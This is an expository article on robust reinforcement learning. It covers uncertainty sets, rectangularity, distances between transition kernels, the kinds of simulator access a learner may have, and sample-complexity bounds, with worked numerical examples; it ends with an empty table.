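# What access to the environment robust reinforcement learning needs

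## The robust learning problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts. The program usually trains in one environment, called the nominal environment, and is then used in another, called the deployment environment. For example, a walking robot may learn in a physics simulator whose friction is slightly wrong, and a stock-ordering rule may learn from last year's demand when next year's customers will buy differently. Behaviour that earned a high reward in training may then earn much less in use. Engineers call the mismatch between the two environments the sim-to-real gap. Robust reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that still performs well when the deployment environment differs from the nominal one within stated limits.

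### A decision process with three states

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand, with a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise, and action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Every action in the good or bad state leads back to the start. Each visit to the good state gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

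A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, a policy that always takes action 1 reaches the good state with probability 0.9 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so its expected return is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 4.26.

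The value function gives this expected return for each starting state: 4.26 from the start, 4.84 from the good state, and 3.84 from the bad one. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. To find the best policy, value iteration starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly updates them with this equation, taking the best action each time. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, about 44 rounds cut it a hundredfold. Some of the theory instead uses undiscounted episodes of fixed length H, which plays roughly the same role as 1/(1 − γ), here 10, in the discounted version.

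### Planning for the worst kernel

All of this supposes that the kernel at deployment is the kernel in training. The robust version replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set U, the set of kernels against which the policy should hold up. Most often U is a ball: every kernel within a radius rho of the nominal one, under some chosen distance. Writing R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under kernel P, the objective is

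max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy, and a kernel that attains it is called a worst kernel. One can view the problem as a game in which the learner commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel.

Pessimism guarantees the learner that the policy's expected return is at least its robust value if the deployment kernel lies in U. If U is built from data so that it contains the true kernel with probability 95%, this lower bound holds with at least that probability. The guarantee does not cover kernels outside U.

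The best policy can also be quite different. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, computed exact solutions for a grid world in which an agent walks to a goal past a cliff and sometimes slips. The optimal route still runs along the edge under the nominal slipping probabilities, but under the worst kernel the optimal policy tends to avoid the cells beside the cliff.

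Memory can also help in a robust problem, which it never does in an ordinary Markov decision process. In the three-state example, suppose that p is either 0 or 1 throughout, but nobody knows which. Any stationary policy that favours one action does badly under one of the two values, so the best stationary policy tosses a fair coin every time and guarantees a return of 2.37. A policy with memory tosses the coin once and uses whether it reached the good state to choose the right action from then on. It guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74.

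### Rectangularity

For a general uncertainty set the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) and notes that it holds even for convex sets. A proof that Grand-Clément adapts from Joel Goh and coauthors shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a standard hard problem, deciding whether a directed graph with n vertices has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its origin. Each vertex becomes a state, the policy has no choices, and every visit to the origin earns a reward of 1. The adversary may choose any probabilities along the graph's edges, provided that those entering each vertex sum to one, as those leaving it do. This condition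 keeps the average time between visits to the origin at n steps or fewer, so the return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γ^n). The adversary can reach this minimum only if every trip lasts exactly n steps, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. Anyone who could compute the worst-case return could therefore tell whether the graph has one.

There is no choice of policy to make in this proof. All the hardness is in the adversary's problem and comes from the inflow constraint, which makes the transition probabilities out of one state depend on those out of the others.

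Rectangularity cuts those ties. In the form that most of the theory uses, the adversary may choose the next-state distribution separately for each state and action, so that U is a product of small sets U(s, a). With the policy held fixed, the adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own: in each state its "action" is a choice of next-state distributions, and its reward is the learner's with the sign flipped. It can minimise state by state, and the separately chosen pieces always assemble into one kernel that belongs to U. This yields the robust Bellman equation,

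V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over next states s′. Applied as an update it is the robust update: the ordinary one, with the expected next value replaced by its worst case. It shrinks errors by the same factor γ, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the operator and its convergence to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), the two papers from which most work on robust Markov decision processes descends. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem later extended the argument to sets that are independent across states but may link the actions within a state. The best policy may then have to randomise.

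Without rectangularity, the worst-case choices for individual states may not be jointly possible under any kernel in the uncertainty set. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a single parameter governs the exits from two states. The adversary does best with a value of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and a state-by-state minimisation uses both values at once, although no kernel in the set does so. The robust Bellman operator still contracts, as Grand-Clément proves for any compact set, so *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) slightly overstates the problem when it says that such sets lack contractive robust Bellman operators. The iteration converges, but its limit need not be the worst-case value of any policy, because it may describe an adversary more powerful than the one in the problem.

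There seems to be little room for a milder assumption if one wants to keep dynamic programming, the state-by-state method of solution. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only the two rectangular forms are compatible with dynamic programming for every reward function. Some other sets work when rewards do not depend on the next state, but in those cases one can construct a rectangular set that gives the same answers.

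Assuming independence across states and actions can make the robust criterion far too conservative, as the three-state example shows. In that example, a single unknown p linked the two actions, so if one led to the bad state, the other led to the good one. Independence gives each action its own p. The adversary then sends both to the bad state, the robust value drops from 4.29 to 0, and the criterion can no longer distinguish a sensible policy from a foolish one. A small radius prevents this in practice, but the error is always toward conservatism. A rectangular set that encloses the plausible kernels usually contains implausible ones too, and the policy gives up some performance to guard against them.

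### Measuring the radius

The meaning of "within rho of the nominal kernel" depends on how distance is measured. For a given state and action, let q be the nominal distribution over next states and p a candidate for the worst one. Most of the literature uses one of four distances between p and q.

Total variation, ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn q into p, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)), and the chi-square divergence, Σ (p(s′) − q(s′))²/q(s′), have no upper limit. Optimal transport assigns a cost to moving one unit of probability from one state to another, often the physical distance between them, and measures the lowest total cost of rearranging q into p. The Wasserstein distances are the most common examples.

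For a learner, the most important difference among them is how they treat next states that the nominal kernel never produces. KL and chi-square both divide by q(s′), so if p gives any probability to a state where q gives zero, the divergence is infinite and no radius, however large, admits p. Wang and colleagues give the worst kernel for KL, which multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential factor that grows as the next state's value falls. This makes bad outcomes more likely, but leaves any outcome with zero nominal probability at zero. Under total variation, the adversary may put up to rho of probability on any state, including one that never appeared in training. Optimal transport also permits new states, but moving probability to them uses more of the radius the farther they are from the familiar ones. This is often more realistic for a robot, since a slight change in friction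 puts the foot down a centimetre away, not in an arbitrary place.

Papers define total variation in two ways that are not always equivalent. The standard formula is ½ Σ |p(s′) − q(s′)|. Many theoretical papers instead write ½ Σ q(s′) |1 − p(s′)/q(s′)|, which treats total variation as an f-divergence, like KL and chi-square. The two formulas agree as long as p stays on states that q can reach. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the second formula implicitly restricts p to those states, while the first does not. Two papers can therefore both use a total variation radius of 0.2 and guard against different changes in the environment. From here on, total variation means the first formula.

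### One robust update

Suppose an action leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10 and with probability 0.1 to a state worth 0. The nominal expectation is 9. A total variation radius of 0.2 allows the adversary to move up to 0.2 of the probability, and it does the most damage by moving all 0.2 from the good state to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the expectation falls to 7. With an immediate reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the ordinary update would store 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 for this action, while the robust update stores 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

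The effect of a given rho depends on the distance, as the next table shows. The last column uses a different nominal kernel, under which the action always leads to the state worth 10, although the environment still contains the state worth 0.

| Distance, with rho = 0.2 | New next states allowed? | Worst expectation, nominal 0.9 / 0.1 | Worst expectation, nominal 1 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | 7.0 | 8.0 |
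| KL | No | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Chi-square | No | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Optimal transport, cost 1 between the two states | Yes | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Optimal transport, cost 2 between the two states | Yes | 8.0 | 9.0 |

KL is the harshest of the five in the middle column. In the last column, neither KL nor chi-square protects against failures that the simulator never produces, however large the radius.

These calculations were easy because we knew the probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner has only samples from the nominal environment, and about nine in ten of them show the state worth 10. As it draws more samples, their average approaches 9. But its update requires 7, the average when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner never samples from that environment.

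Part of the way round this is a reformulation that Shi and colleagues take from Iyengar and that Lu and colleagues prove for the wider definition of total variation. Write (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For non-negative values, the worst expectation equals

max over η of [ η − E(η − V(s′))₊ − rho × (η − min V)₊ ],

where η is a single number that ranges from 0 to the largest possible value, E is the expectation under the nominal kernel, and min V is the lowest value of any state. In the example the bracket comes to η − 0.1η − 0.2η = 0.7η for η up to 10 and falls beyond that, so the maximum is 7, as before. The search over kernels has become a search over one number, and the only expectation left is one that nominal samples can estimate.

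The formula still poses two obstacles. First, the maximum is outside the expectation, so replacing the expectation with a sample average gives a biased answer when there are few samples. Second, min V is taken over every state in the environment, including states that the nominal kernel may never reach. A learner confined to ordinary episodes may have no evidence about the value of those states.

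## The kinds of access and how they differ

More control over the training environment would help with both obstacles. Drawing several independent next states from the same state and action reduces the bias of a sampled robust update. Starting episodes in states that ordinary episodes never reach provides the missing evidence about min V. Many training environments don't allow either kind of control, though some allow both.

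### What the learner submits and what it gets back

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) sorts the access models of learning theory by how the learner collects its data. The table below uses those definitions and adds the known kernel and the single trajectory, which robust methods also use. "The usual start" means a state drawn from the environment's starting distribution.

| Access | The learner submits | The learner gets back |
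|---|---|---|
| Known kernel | Nothing | The probability of every next state, for every state and action |
| Generative model | Any state and any action | One sampled next state and a reward |
| Local simulator | A policy, with either the usual start or a state it has already visited | A run from there to the end of the episode |
| Resets to a given distribution μ | A policy, with either the usual start or a random draw from μ | A run from there to the end of the episode |
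| Interactive access | A policy | One whole episode from the usual start |
| One trajectory of a fixed policy | Nothing | One unbroken run of states, actions and rewards |
| Fixed dataset | Nothing | A list of recorded transitions |

Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, call a generative model in this sense random access, and Li also calls it a global simulator. The term is unrelated to generative AI.

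A learner that knows the kernel doesn't need samples. Finding the best policy is then a purely computational problem, as Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) point out in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*. The learner can also calculate a robust update exactly, as in the example that gave 7.3.

The usefulness of resets to μ depends on how well μ covers the states that the policies under consideration visit. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of the probability that one of these policies visits a state at a given step to the probability that μ draws that state. If a policy is in some state 30% of the time at step 5, and μ draws that state 5% of the time, the coefficient is at least 6. If μ never draws a state that one of the policies visits, the coefficient is infinite.

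A single trajectory has no resets, and it provides information about every state and action only if the fixed policy keeps returning to all of them. Lu and colleagues note that two early online algorithms for robust learning, by Wang and Zou (2021) and by Badrinath and Kalathil (2021), assume such an exploratory policy and so do not address the problem of exploration.

What counts as a sample also changes from row to row. Li counts each transition as a sample for a generative model or a dataset, and each episode of up to H steps as a sample for the other models in that classification. The difference doesn't matter when asking whether a problem needs polynomially or exponentially many samples. It can mislead in robust learning, where the bound that Lu and colleagues prove changes by only about a factor of H between the smallest radius and the largest.

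### Which access can imitate which

One kind of access can imitate another if the learner can reproduce the other's answers with its own queries. Four of the seven form a chain, with each arrow pointing to the weaker kind:

known kernel → generative model → local simulator → interactive access

A learner that knows the kernel can draw the random next states itself. A learner with a generative model can run an episode by requesting one next state at a time, provided it can also obtain a starting state, and can return to an earlier state by querying it again. A local simulator is equivalent to interactive access if the learner never uses the resets.

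A weaker kind of access can imitate a stronger one only under special conditions. In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, interactive access can imitate a local simulator, because repeating the same actions leads back to the same state. In a random environment, the learner has to wait for the state to come up again. If an episode reaches it with probability 0.001, one more sample from it takes about a thousand episodes, and if states are camera images, the same one may never recur. A local simulator can imitate a generative model only if the learner can first reach every state. This condition fails under support shift, where deployment reaches states that training never or hardly ever reaches. Lu and colleagues prove that, under support shift, some robust problems are tractable with a generative model but intractable with interactive access.

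Resets to μ do not fit into the chain. A learner that ignores μ still has interactive access, but it cannot choose which state μ draws or ask for the same one twice. A learner with a generative model can imitate μ if it can list all S states, because picking one uniformly at random gives a concentrability coefficient of at most S. In a huge state space, it may not know which states to query. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) construct a problem in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* where only about one in 2^H of the observations the learner could query belongs to the useful states, so it cannot assemble a good μ with any polynomial number of queries.

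The same paper introduces hybrid resets, which combine a local simulator with resets to μ, and calls them the strongest form of access. It also describes a generative model as perhaps the strongest possible. In general, neither can do everything the other can, because hybrid resets can start only from states that μ or an earlier run has produced, and a generative model does not include access to μ.

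Datasets are harder to rank. A dataset with 40 records of a state-action pair supports only 40 queries about that pair. A learner with interactive access can reproduce a dataset if it knows which policy collected the data in the nominal environment, but not if the data include states that ordinary episodes never reach, perhaps because an engineer placed the machine there by hand. Li's definition also requires the recorded state-action pairs to be independent draws, which rules out a log of one long run.

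### May the learner change the dynamics?

In all seven cases, the next states come only from the nominal kernel. Whether the learner may change that kernel during training is a separate question.

With intervention access, the learner can apply forces, replace actions or otherwise disturb the environment during an episode. An adjustable simulator lets the learner set physical or logical parameters, such as friction or customer arrival rate, before a run. If no such parameters are exposed, the learner may still be able to switch between several prebuilt simulators.

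These powers can produce different sets of kernels. In the three-state example, action 1 led to the good state with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. Suppose an adversary may replace the learner's action in 20% of steps. When the learner picks action 1, the probability of the good state can fall to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, whereas a total variation ball of radius 0.2 would let it fall to 0.70. More importantly, replacing actions cannot lead to a next state that no action in the simulator reaches from the current state, but changing the friction might.

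Being able to choose the simulator's state is independent of being able to change its parameters. A racing game may let the user set tyre grip but allow only whole races from the starting line. A compiled simulator with a save function can return to any visited state, even though nobody can edit its constants. The distinction blurs when a simulator stores friction in the same record as positions and velocities, because a query for "this pose, with friction 0.4" then sets both state and parameter. It helps to treat whatever changes during a run as state and whatever stays fixed until the run ends as a parameter.

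The next table gives the access that each family of robust methods typically needs.

| Family of methods | Access to the environment | Change to the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Robust dynamic programming | Known kernel | None |
| Robust planning from samples | Generative model | None |
| Resampling towards the worst kernel | Local simulator | None inside the simulator: the learner draws several next states and tends to continue from a bad one |
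| Robust updates along one run | One trajectory of a fixed policy | None |
| Virtual transitions (recorded transitions that the learner alters in its update) | Interactive access or a fixed dataset | None |
| Robust exploration | Interactive access | None |
| Offline robust learning | Fixed dataset | None |
| Offline data with new interaction | Fixed dataset and interactive access | None |
| Adversarial training | Interactive access | Intervention during the run |
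| Training on varied parameters | Interactive access | New parameters before each run |
| Training on several simulators | Interactive access to each | A switch between runs |

Methods that do not change the dynamics have to infer the worst case from nominal samples, so they need a distance and a radius rho. Adversarial training and training on varied parameters produce bad cases directly and can do without rho. However, they prepare the policy only for the kernels that the available pushes or parameter settings can produce, and that set need not resemble a ball.

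Robust exploration is the newest of the theoretical settings. Besides the work of Lu and colleagues, it includes two papers from 2025. *ORVIT* notes that work of this kind generally relies on extra structure, such as a fail-state. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* studies games with several learners.

### Why "has a simulator" settles neither question

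*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* describes a generative model as essentially a perfect oracle or simulator that the learner can query. Lu and colleagues distinguish the two, defining a generative model as a mechanism that returns a next state on request and a simulator as a training environment built to mimic the real one. Their usage is safer because the word "simulator" describes the environment without specifying what the learner may do with it. Yin and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning algorithms use simulators only by running whole episodes, as if they were learning in the real world.

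A simulator may be the deployment environment itself, as in chess or a video game, in which case there is no sim-to-real gap. In robotics, the simulator is usually a simplified model of the deployment environment.

Kinds of access also differ in whether the simulator is still available after training. AlphaGo, the Go program, used one during play as well as in training. Mhammedi and colleagues call a policy non-executable if choosing an action requires simulator queries, and they aim mainly for policies that need none. A robust learner has a further reason to avoid these queries, because a policy that queries the training simulator at deployment is planning with the nominal kernel, which may not match the real environment.

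### Checkpoints and random seeds

The usual way to build a local simulator is checkpointing, which means saving the program's complete state and loading it later. Yin and colleagues do this for small Python environments by copying the whole environment object. For Atari games, they save the emulator's state and the last four frames, because their agents see four frames at a time and the emulator's state alone would not restore them. Because memory is limited, their Atari runs save a checkpoint every ten observations and keep up to a million, discarding the oldest.

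Their method usually starts an episode from a saved state whose value the agent is unsure of, and sometimes from the usual start. In 2023 they tested it on Deep Sea, a 50 × 50 grid where the agent must make 50 correct moves in a row to earn the large reward. Three of four agents earned essentially nothing in 300,000 queries with interactive access, but all four did much better with checkpoints. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, checkpoints raised one agent's average score over five runs from about 4,400 to 6,200, against a human average of 4,753. They brought no clear gain on Venture, where rewards are more frequent, and none on Pitfall, where the agent scored about zero with or without them.

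If a checkpoint also restores the random number generator, repeating the same action gives the same next state every time, so ten restorations yield ten copies of one draw. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the average over the copies is either 10 or 0, not close to the expected value of 9. Such a checkpoint returns to visited states but does not sample from the kernel there, so it works as a local simulator only if the user reseeds the generator after each restoration. Copying a Python object also copies any generator inside it, and the code that Yin and colleagues print has no reseeding step. This omission probably matters little for their purpose, which is to explore onward from the restored state, but it would invalidate an estimate of how widely the next states vary.

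A learner that can choose the random numbers has more power than one with only a generative model. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) define a deterministic simulative model as a function that takes a state, an action and one or more random numbers p between 0 and 1, and returns the next state. If p is drawn at random, the function acts as a generative model. If a list of random numbers is fixed in advance, the learner can test every policy on the same numbers, and can search for a policy by optimising an ordinary deterministic function. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, the function might return the good state whenever p is at most 0.9. A learner that knows there is a single cutoff can find it to within a thousandth by halving the interval ten times, whereas random sampling needs about 90,000 draws for a standard error of that size. Ng and Jordan remark that most computer implementations of a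 generative model already contain such a function and only need to give the learner access to it. A physical system with resets does not readily provide one.

### Deterministic engines, impossible states and real robots

A physics engine without randomness can satisfy the definition of a generative model, but one query for a state and action reveals their full transition distribution. The earlier example with nominal probabilities 1 and 0 showed that KL and chi-square offer no protection around such a kernel, because they don't allow next states to which it assigns probability 0. The learner must therefore use a distance that does allow them, add noise to the engine, or change its dynamics.

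The definition of a generative model also assumes that the learner can name valid states. Yin and colleagues point out that the learner would have to know which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are genuine frames of a game. Given an impossible state, such as an arm halfway through a table, a simulator may report an error, move the arm to a nearby valid pose or return meaningless results. Meaningless results are dangerous under total variation because min V is taken over every state the learner considers possible. If the earlier example included one impossible state with a value of −100, an adversary with radius 0.2 would move 0.2 of the probability there, lowering the worst expectation from 7 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −13. A local simulator avoids this problem because it returns only to states that have occurred.

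A real robot that its operators can only return to its starting pose offers interactive access, and small errors in placing it become part of the starting distribution. If the operators can set it down in various poses, it offers resets to a distribution over motionless states, but they cannot put it back in mid-stride with every joint at its former speed. A robot that cannot be reset at all supplies one trajectory. Operators may still be able to intervene on any of these robots, for example by pushing it or strapping a weight to its back.

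### Effects of access without an uncertainty set

Access changes what theory can guarantee even when rho is zero and the learner will be judged in the environment where it trained. Mhammedi and colleagues prove such a result for a local simulator. Their learner faces too many states to tabulate, but has a finite class Q of candidate value functions that includes the optimal one. The environment has a coverability coefficient C, the lowest concentrability coefficient that any μ could achieve, although the learner need not know that μ. Their algorithm, SimGolf, finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, using on the order of

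H⁵ C² log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

samples, up to logarithmic factors.

SimGolf discards candidates that violate the Bellman equation. With only one sampled next state per visit, a candidate's squared error includes both its real violation and noise from the randomness of that next state. The amount of noise differs between candidates, so a wrong one can look better than the right one. SimGolf therefore returns to each visited state and action, draws many independent next states and averages over them. The number of episodes and the number of draws per visit both grow as 1/ε², so the total number of draws grows as 1/ε⁴.

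Earlier algorithms with interactive access needed stronger assumptions about the candidate class. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that interactive access cannot match their result. SimGolf requires too much computation to be practical.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a separation between resets to a distribution μ alone and such resets combined with a local simulator. Their result is for the agnostic setting, where the learner seeks the best policy in a class that may not contain an optimal one. They construct problems with horizon H, two actions, 2^H policies and a μ whose concentrability coefficient is 6. With only resets to μ, any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class needs exponentially many samples in H to come within 1/16 of the best. If the learner also has a local simulator, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples on problems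 of this type.

The construction is a combination lock with H correct actions in sequence. Each state is good, bad or a decoy, but the learner sees only an image that almost never recurs. At the last step, the correct action earns 1 in a good state and 0 in a decoy, the other action does the reverse, and a bad state gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Since μ draws good states a quarter of the time, decoys a quarter and bad states half, either action earns 1 half the time, and the results carry no information. But a learner that can return to the same image can try both actions there several times. One action always earns 1 in a good state, the other always earns 1 in a decoy, and both give mixed results in a bad state. Once the learner can tell the last states apart, it can work backwards to the earlier ones.

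Stronger access does not always help this much. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that in a related lock, the learner needs exponentially many queries even with a generative model, although the coverability coefficient is only 2. This is consistent with the guarantee for SimGolf, which depends on log |Q|, where Q is the class of value functions the learner starts with. For this lock, log |Q| would be exponential in H.

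## Sampling any state and action on demand

A learner with a generative model fails on the lock just described because the lock has exponentially many observations. With the same access, a learner that can list all S states and A actions can simply sample every state-action pair equally often, estimate the kernel, and plan with the estimate.

### Estimating the kernel and planning with it

Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, call this method robust empirical value iteration, while Shi and colleagues call it distributionally robust value iteration. The learner requests N next states for each state-action pair, or NSA samples in all for S states and A actions. If 88 of 100 draws for some pair land in a good state and 12 in a bad one, the learner estimates the two probabilities as 0.88 and 0.12. The estimates for all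 pairs form the empirical kernel. The learner then places a ball of radius rho around it, sets every value to zero and repeats the robust update until the values settle. The final policy takes the highest-valued action in each state.

In the earlier total variation example, where the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, these estimates would give a worst expectation of 6.8 instead of 7.

A learner with interactive access has to find a policy that reaches a state before it can collect data there. With a generative model, it can sample from any state and action directly. Sampling from a state that ordinary episodes reach once in a million runs is as easy as sampling from the starting state, so the bounds below don't depend on how hard states are to reach.

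Li, Ren and colleagues showed the difference in a small 2022 experiment, reported in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*. Their environment had one starting state, two actions and four possible second states. The simulator never enters one of those second states, but at deployment one action may lead there with probability up to u. They tested four methods with 20,000 interactions each, at six values of u between 0.001 and 0.5. Under the worst perturbation, only robust planning with a generative model found the right policy every time. Robust versions of Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that learn from episodes, did badly when u was large because they never visited the missing state and could not estimate its value. A planner that had the generative model but ignored the perturbation also failed. The example was designed to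 produce this result, but the same thing will happen wherever the worst case runs through a state that training episodes do not reach.

### The number of samples under total variation

The usual goal is to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best from every starting state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The running example has S = 1,000 states, A = 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return. Its sample counts leave out constants and logarithms. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) = 10¹⁰ samples, and no method can improve on this rate.

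The first bounds for the robust problem were far higher. According to the comparison by Shi and colleagues, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) proved that S²A/(rho²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples suffice. This bound is 2.5 × 10¹⁶ in the example at rho = 0.2, and it goes to infinity as rho shrinks to zero, even though the robust problem then approaches the ordinary one. Panaganti and Kalathil removed the dependence on rho and obtained S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), or 10¹⁵ in the example.

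The extra factor of S in both bounds comes from a difficulty in the proof. Standard inequalities bound the gap between a sample average and its expectation for a value function fixed in advance, but value iteration computes its value function from the same samples. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore prove that the estimates are accurate for all value functions at once, by covering the space of these functions with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with S, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which adds the factor of S. They left open whether this factor was unavoidable.

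It was not. Shi and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument, which roughly means comparing the computed values with those of a slightly altered problem that does not depend on one chosen part of the data. They prove that

SA / (ε² (1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, rho))

samples suffice, up to constants and logarithms. This gives 10¹⁰ samples in the example for any radius of 0.01 or less, and 5 × 10⁸ at rho = 0.2. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would take about three hours for the larger number and eight minutes for the smaller one. The bound of Panaganti and Kalathil would have asked for 32 years.

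Shi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They construct pairs of robust problems so similar that, with fewer samples, any method has at least a one in eight chance of missing the target on one of them. At γ = 0.99, this theorem covers only errors of up to about 0.05, so although the figures for ε = 1 are sufficient, nobody has proved them necessary.

Planning also takes computation and memory. Panaganti and Kalathil's formula gives about 1,120 rounds in the example. (The theorem of Shi and colleagues gives a count proportional to log(N/(1 − γ)), which seems to lack a factor of 1/(1 − γ), since each round reduces the error only by a factor of γ.) Each round goes through the whole kernel table, which has S²A = 10⁷ entries. Some learners need only a Q-table, which stores one value per state-action pair and so has 10⁴ entries, and they update it directly from a few draws at a time.

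### Why a larger radius can make learning cheaper

A stronger adversary reduces the differences in value between states. Fix a policy, and let D be the gap between its highest and lowest robust values. From any state, the adversary may send the process to the worst state with probability rho and otherwise follow the nominal kernel, because this changes the next-state distribution by at most rho in total variation. The value of every state is then at most

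1 + γ [(1 − rho) max V + rho min V].

If we apply this to the best state and subtract min V, we get D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − rho)D, so D ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γ rho). In the example, D can be as large as 100 at rho = 0 but no more than 4.8 at rho = 0.2, because the adversary then moves the process from any state to the worst one within about five steps on average.

Shi and colleagues prove a slightly looser version of this inequality and use it to control the sampling error. If the next states differ little in value, errors in their estimated probabilities have little effect. The accumulated error over a run is of order √(D/((1 − γ)²N)), and setting this equal to ε gives their bound of N = D/((1 − γ)²ε²) draws per pair. The argument relies on the broad definition of total variation, under which the adversary can always reach the worst state. Shi and colleagues write the broad and narrow formulas as equal, but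 their robust update takes the minimum over every state, as the broad one requires.

The saving applies to a fixed absolute error. An error of 1 is 1% of the largest possible gap between states at rho = 0 but about 20% at rho = 0.2. Keeping the error at 1% of the gap would take about 2 × 10¹¹ samples at the larger radius, twenty times the ordinary number. The fairer comparison depends on the use. At rho = 0.2, two policies can still differ in return by nearly 100 if one earns a reward in every state and the other earns none. An error of 1 is small relative to that difference.

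### Chi-square and KL

A total variation adversary can add at most rho to the probability of a bad outcome, however rare the outcome is, while a chi-square adversary magnifies the probability of rare outcomes. If an action leads to a bad state with probability q and to a good one otherwise, the worst probability of the bad state is q + √(rho q(1 − q)). With rho = 1, a bad state with a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 has a worst probability of about 1 in 100. If the good state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, raising q from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowers the ordinary expectation by 0.001 but the worst expectation by 0.042. The learner therefore has to estimate the probabilities of rare events much more precisely than it would for the ordinary expectation.

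In the preprint of their paper, Shi and colleagues prove that SA(1 + rho)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples suffice under chi-square. Their lower bound matches this near rho = 1, where the robust problem requires 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one, or 100 times as many in the example. For radii between about 5 and a million, though, the lower bound fell below the ordinary sample requirement, so it was unclear whether robustness required many more samples there too. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, credit Shi and colleagues with sharper results that remove the doubt. The new lower bound is the ordinary requirement multiplied by 1 + rho/(1 − γ), and the new upper bound replaces rho in that factor with the larger of rho and √rho. This fits the abstract of the journal version, where Shi and colleagues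 conclude that the chi-square requirement "far exceeds" the ordinary one, after saying in the preprint only that it often can.

KL has the same sensitivity to rare events, and it also cannot account for outcomes missing from the sample. Ten draws from the pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 miss the bad state about 35% of the time. The empirical kernel then gives that state probability zero, and a KL adversary cannot raise it. At rho = 0.2, the learner computes a worst-case expectation of 10 when the true value is 6.7. A total variation adversary can still move probability to the bad state, so the learner computes 8 when the true value is 7.

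Bounds for KL therefore tend to depend on p_min, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Panaganti and Kalathil had a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)) instead, which is about 10⁴³ in the example. For radii below 1, Wang and colleagues now prove an upper bound equal to the ordinary cost multiplied by

1 + min(exp(rho/p_min), √rho/p_min, 1/p_min) + √rho/(1 − γ).

When rho is smaller than both p_min and (1 − γ)², this is a constant, so a little robustness requires almost no extra samples. When rho is between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min), the lower bound is the number of samples ordinary reinforcement learning needs, multiplied by the largest of 1, rho e^rho/(1 − γ) and rho²(1 − γ)/p_min.

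| Uncertainty set in the running example | Samples that suffice | Rate in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
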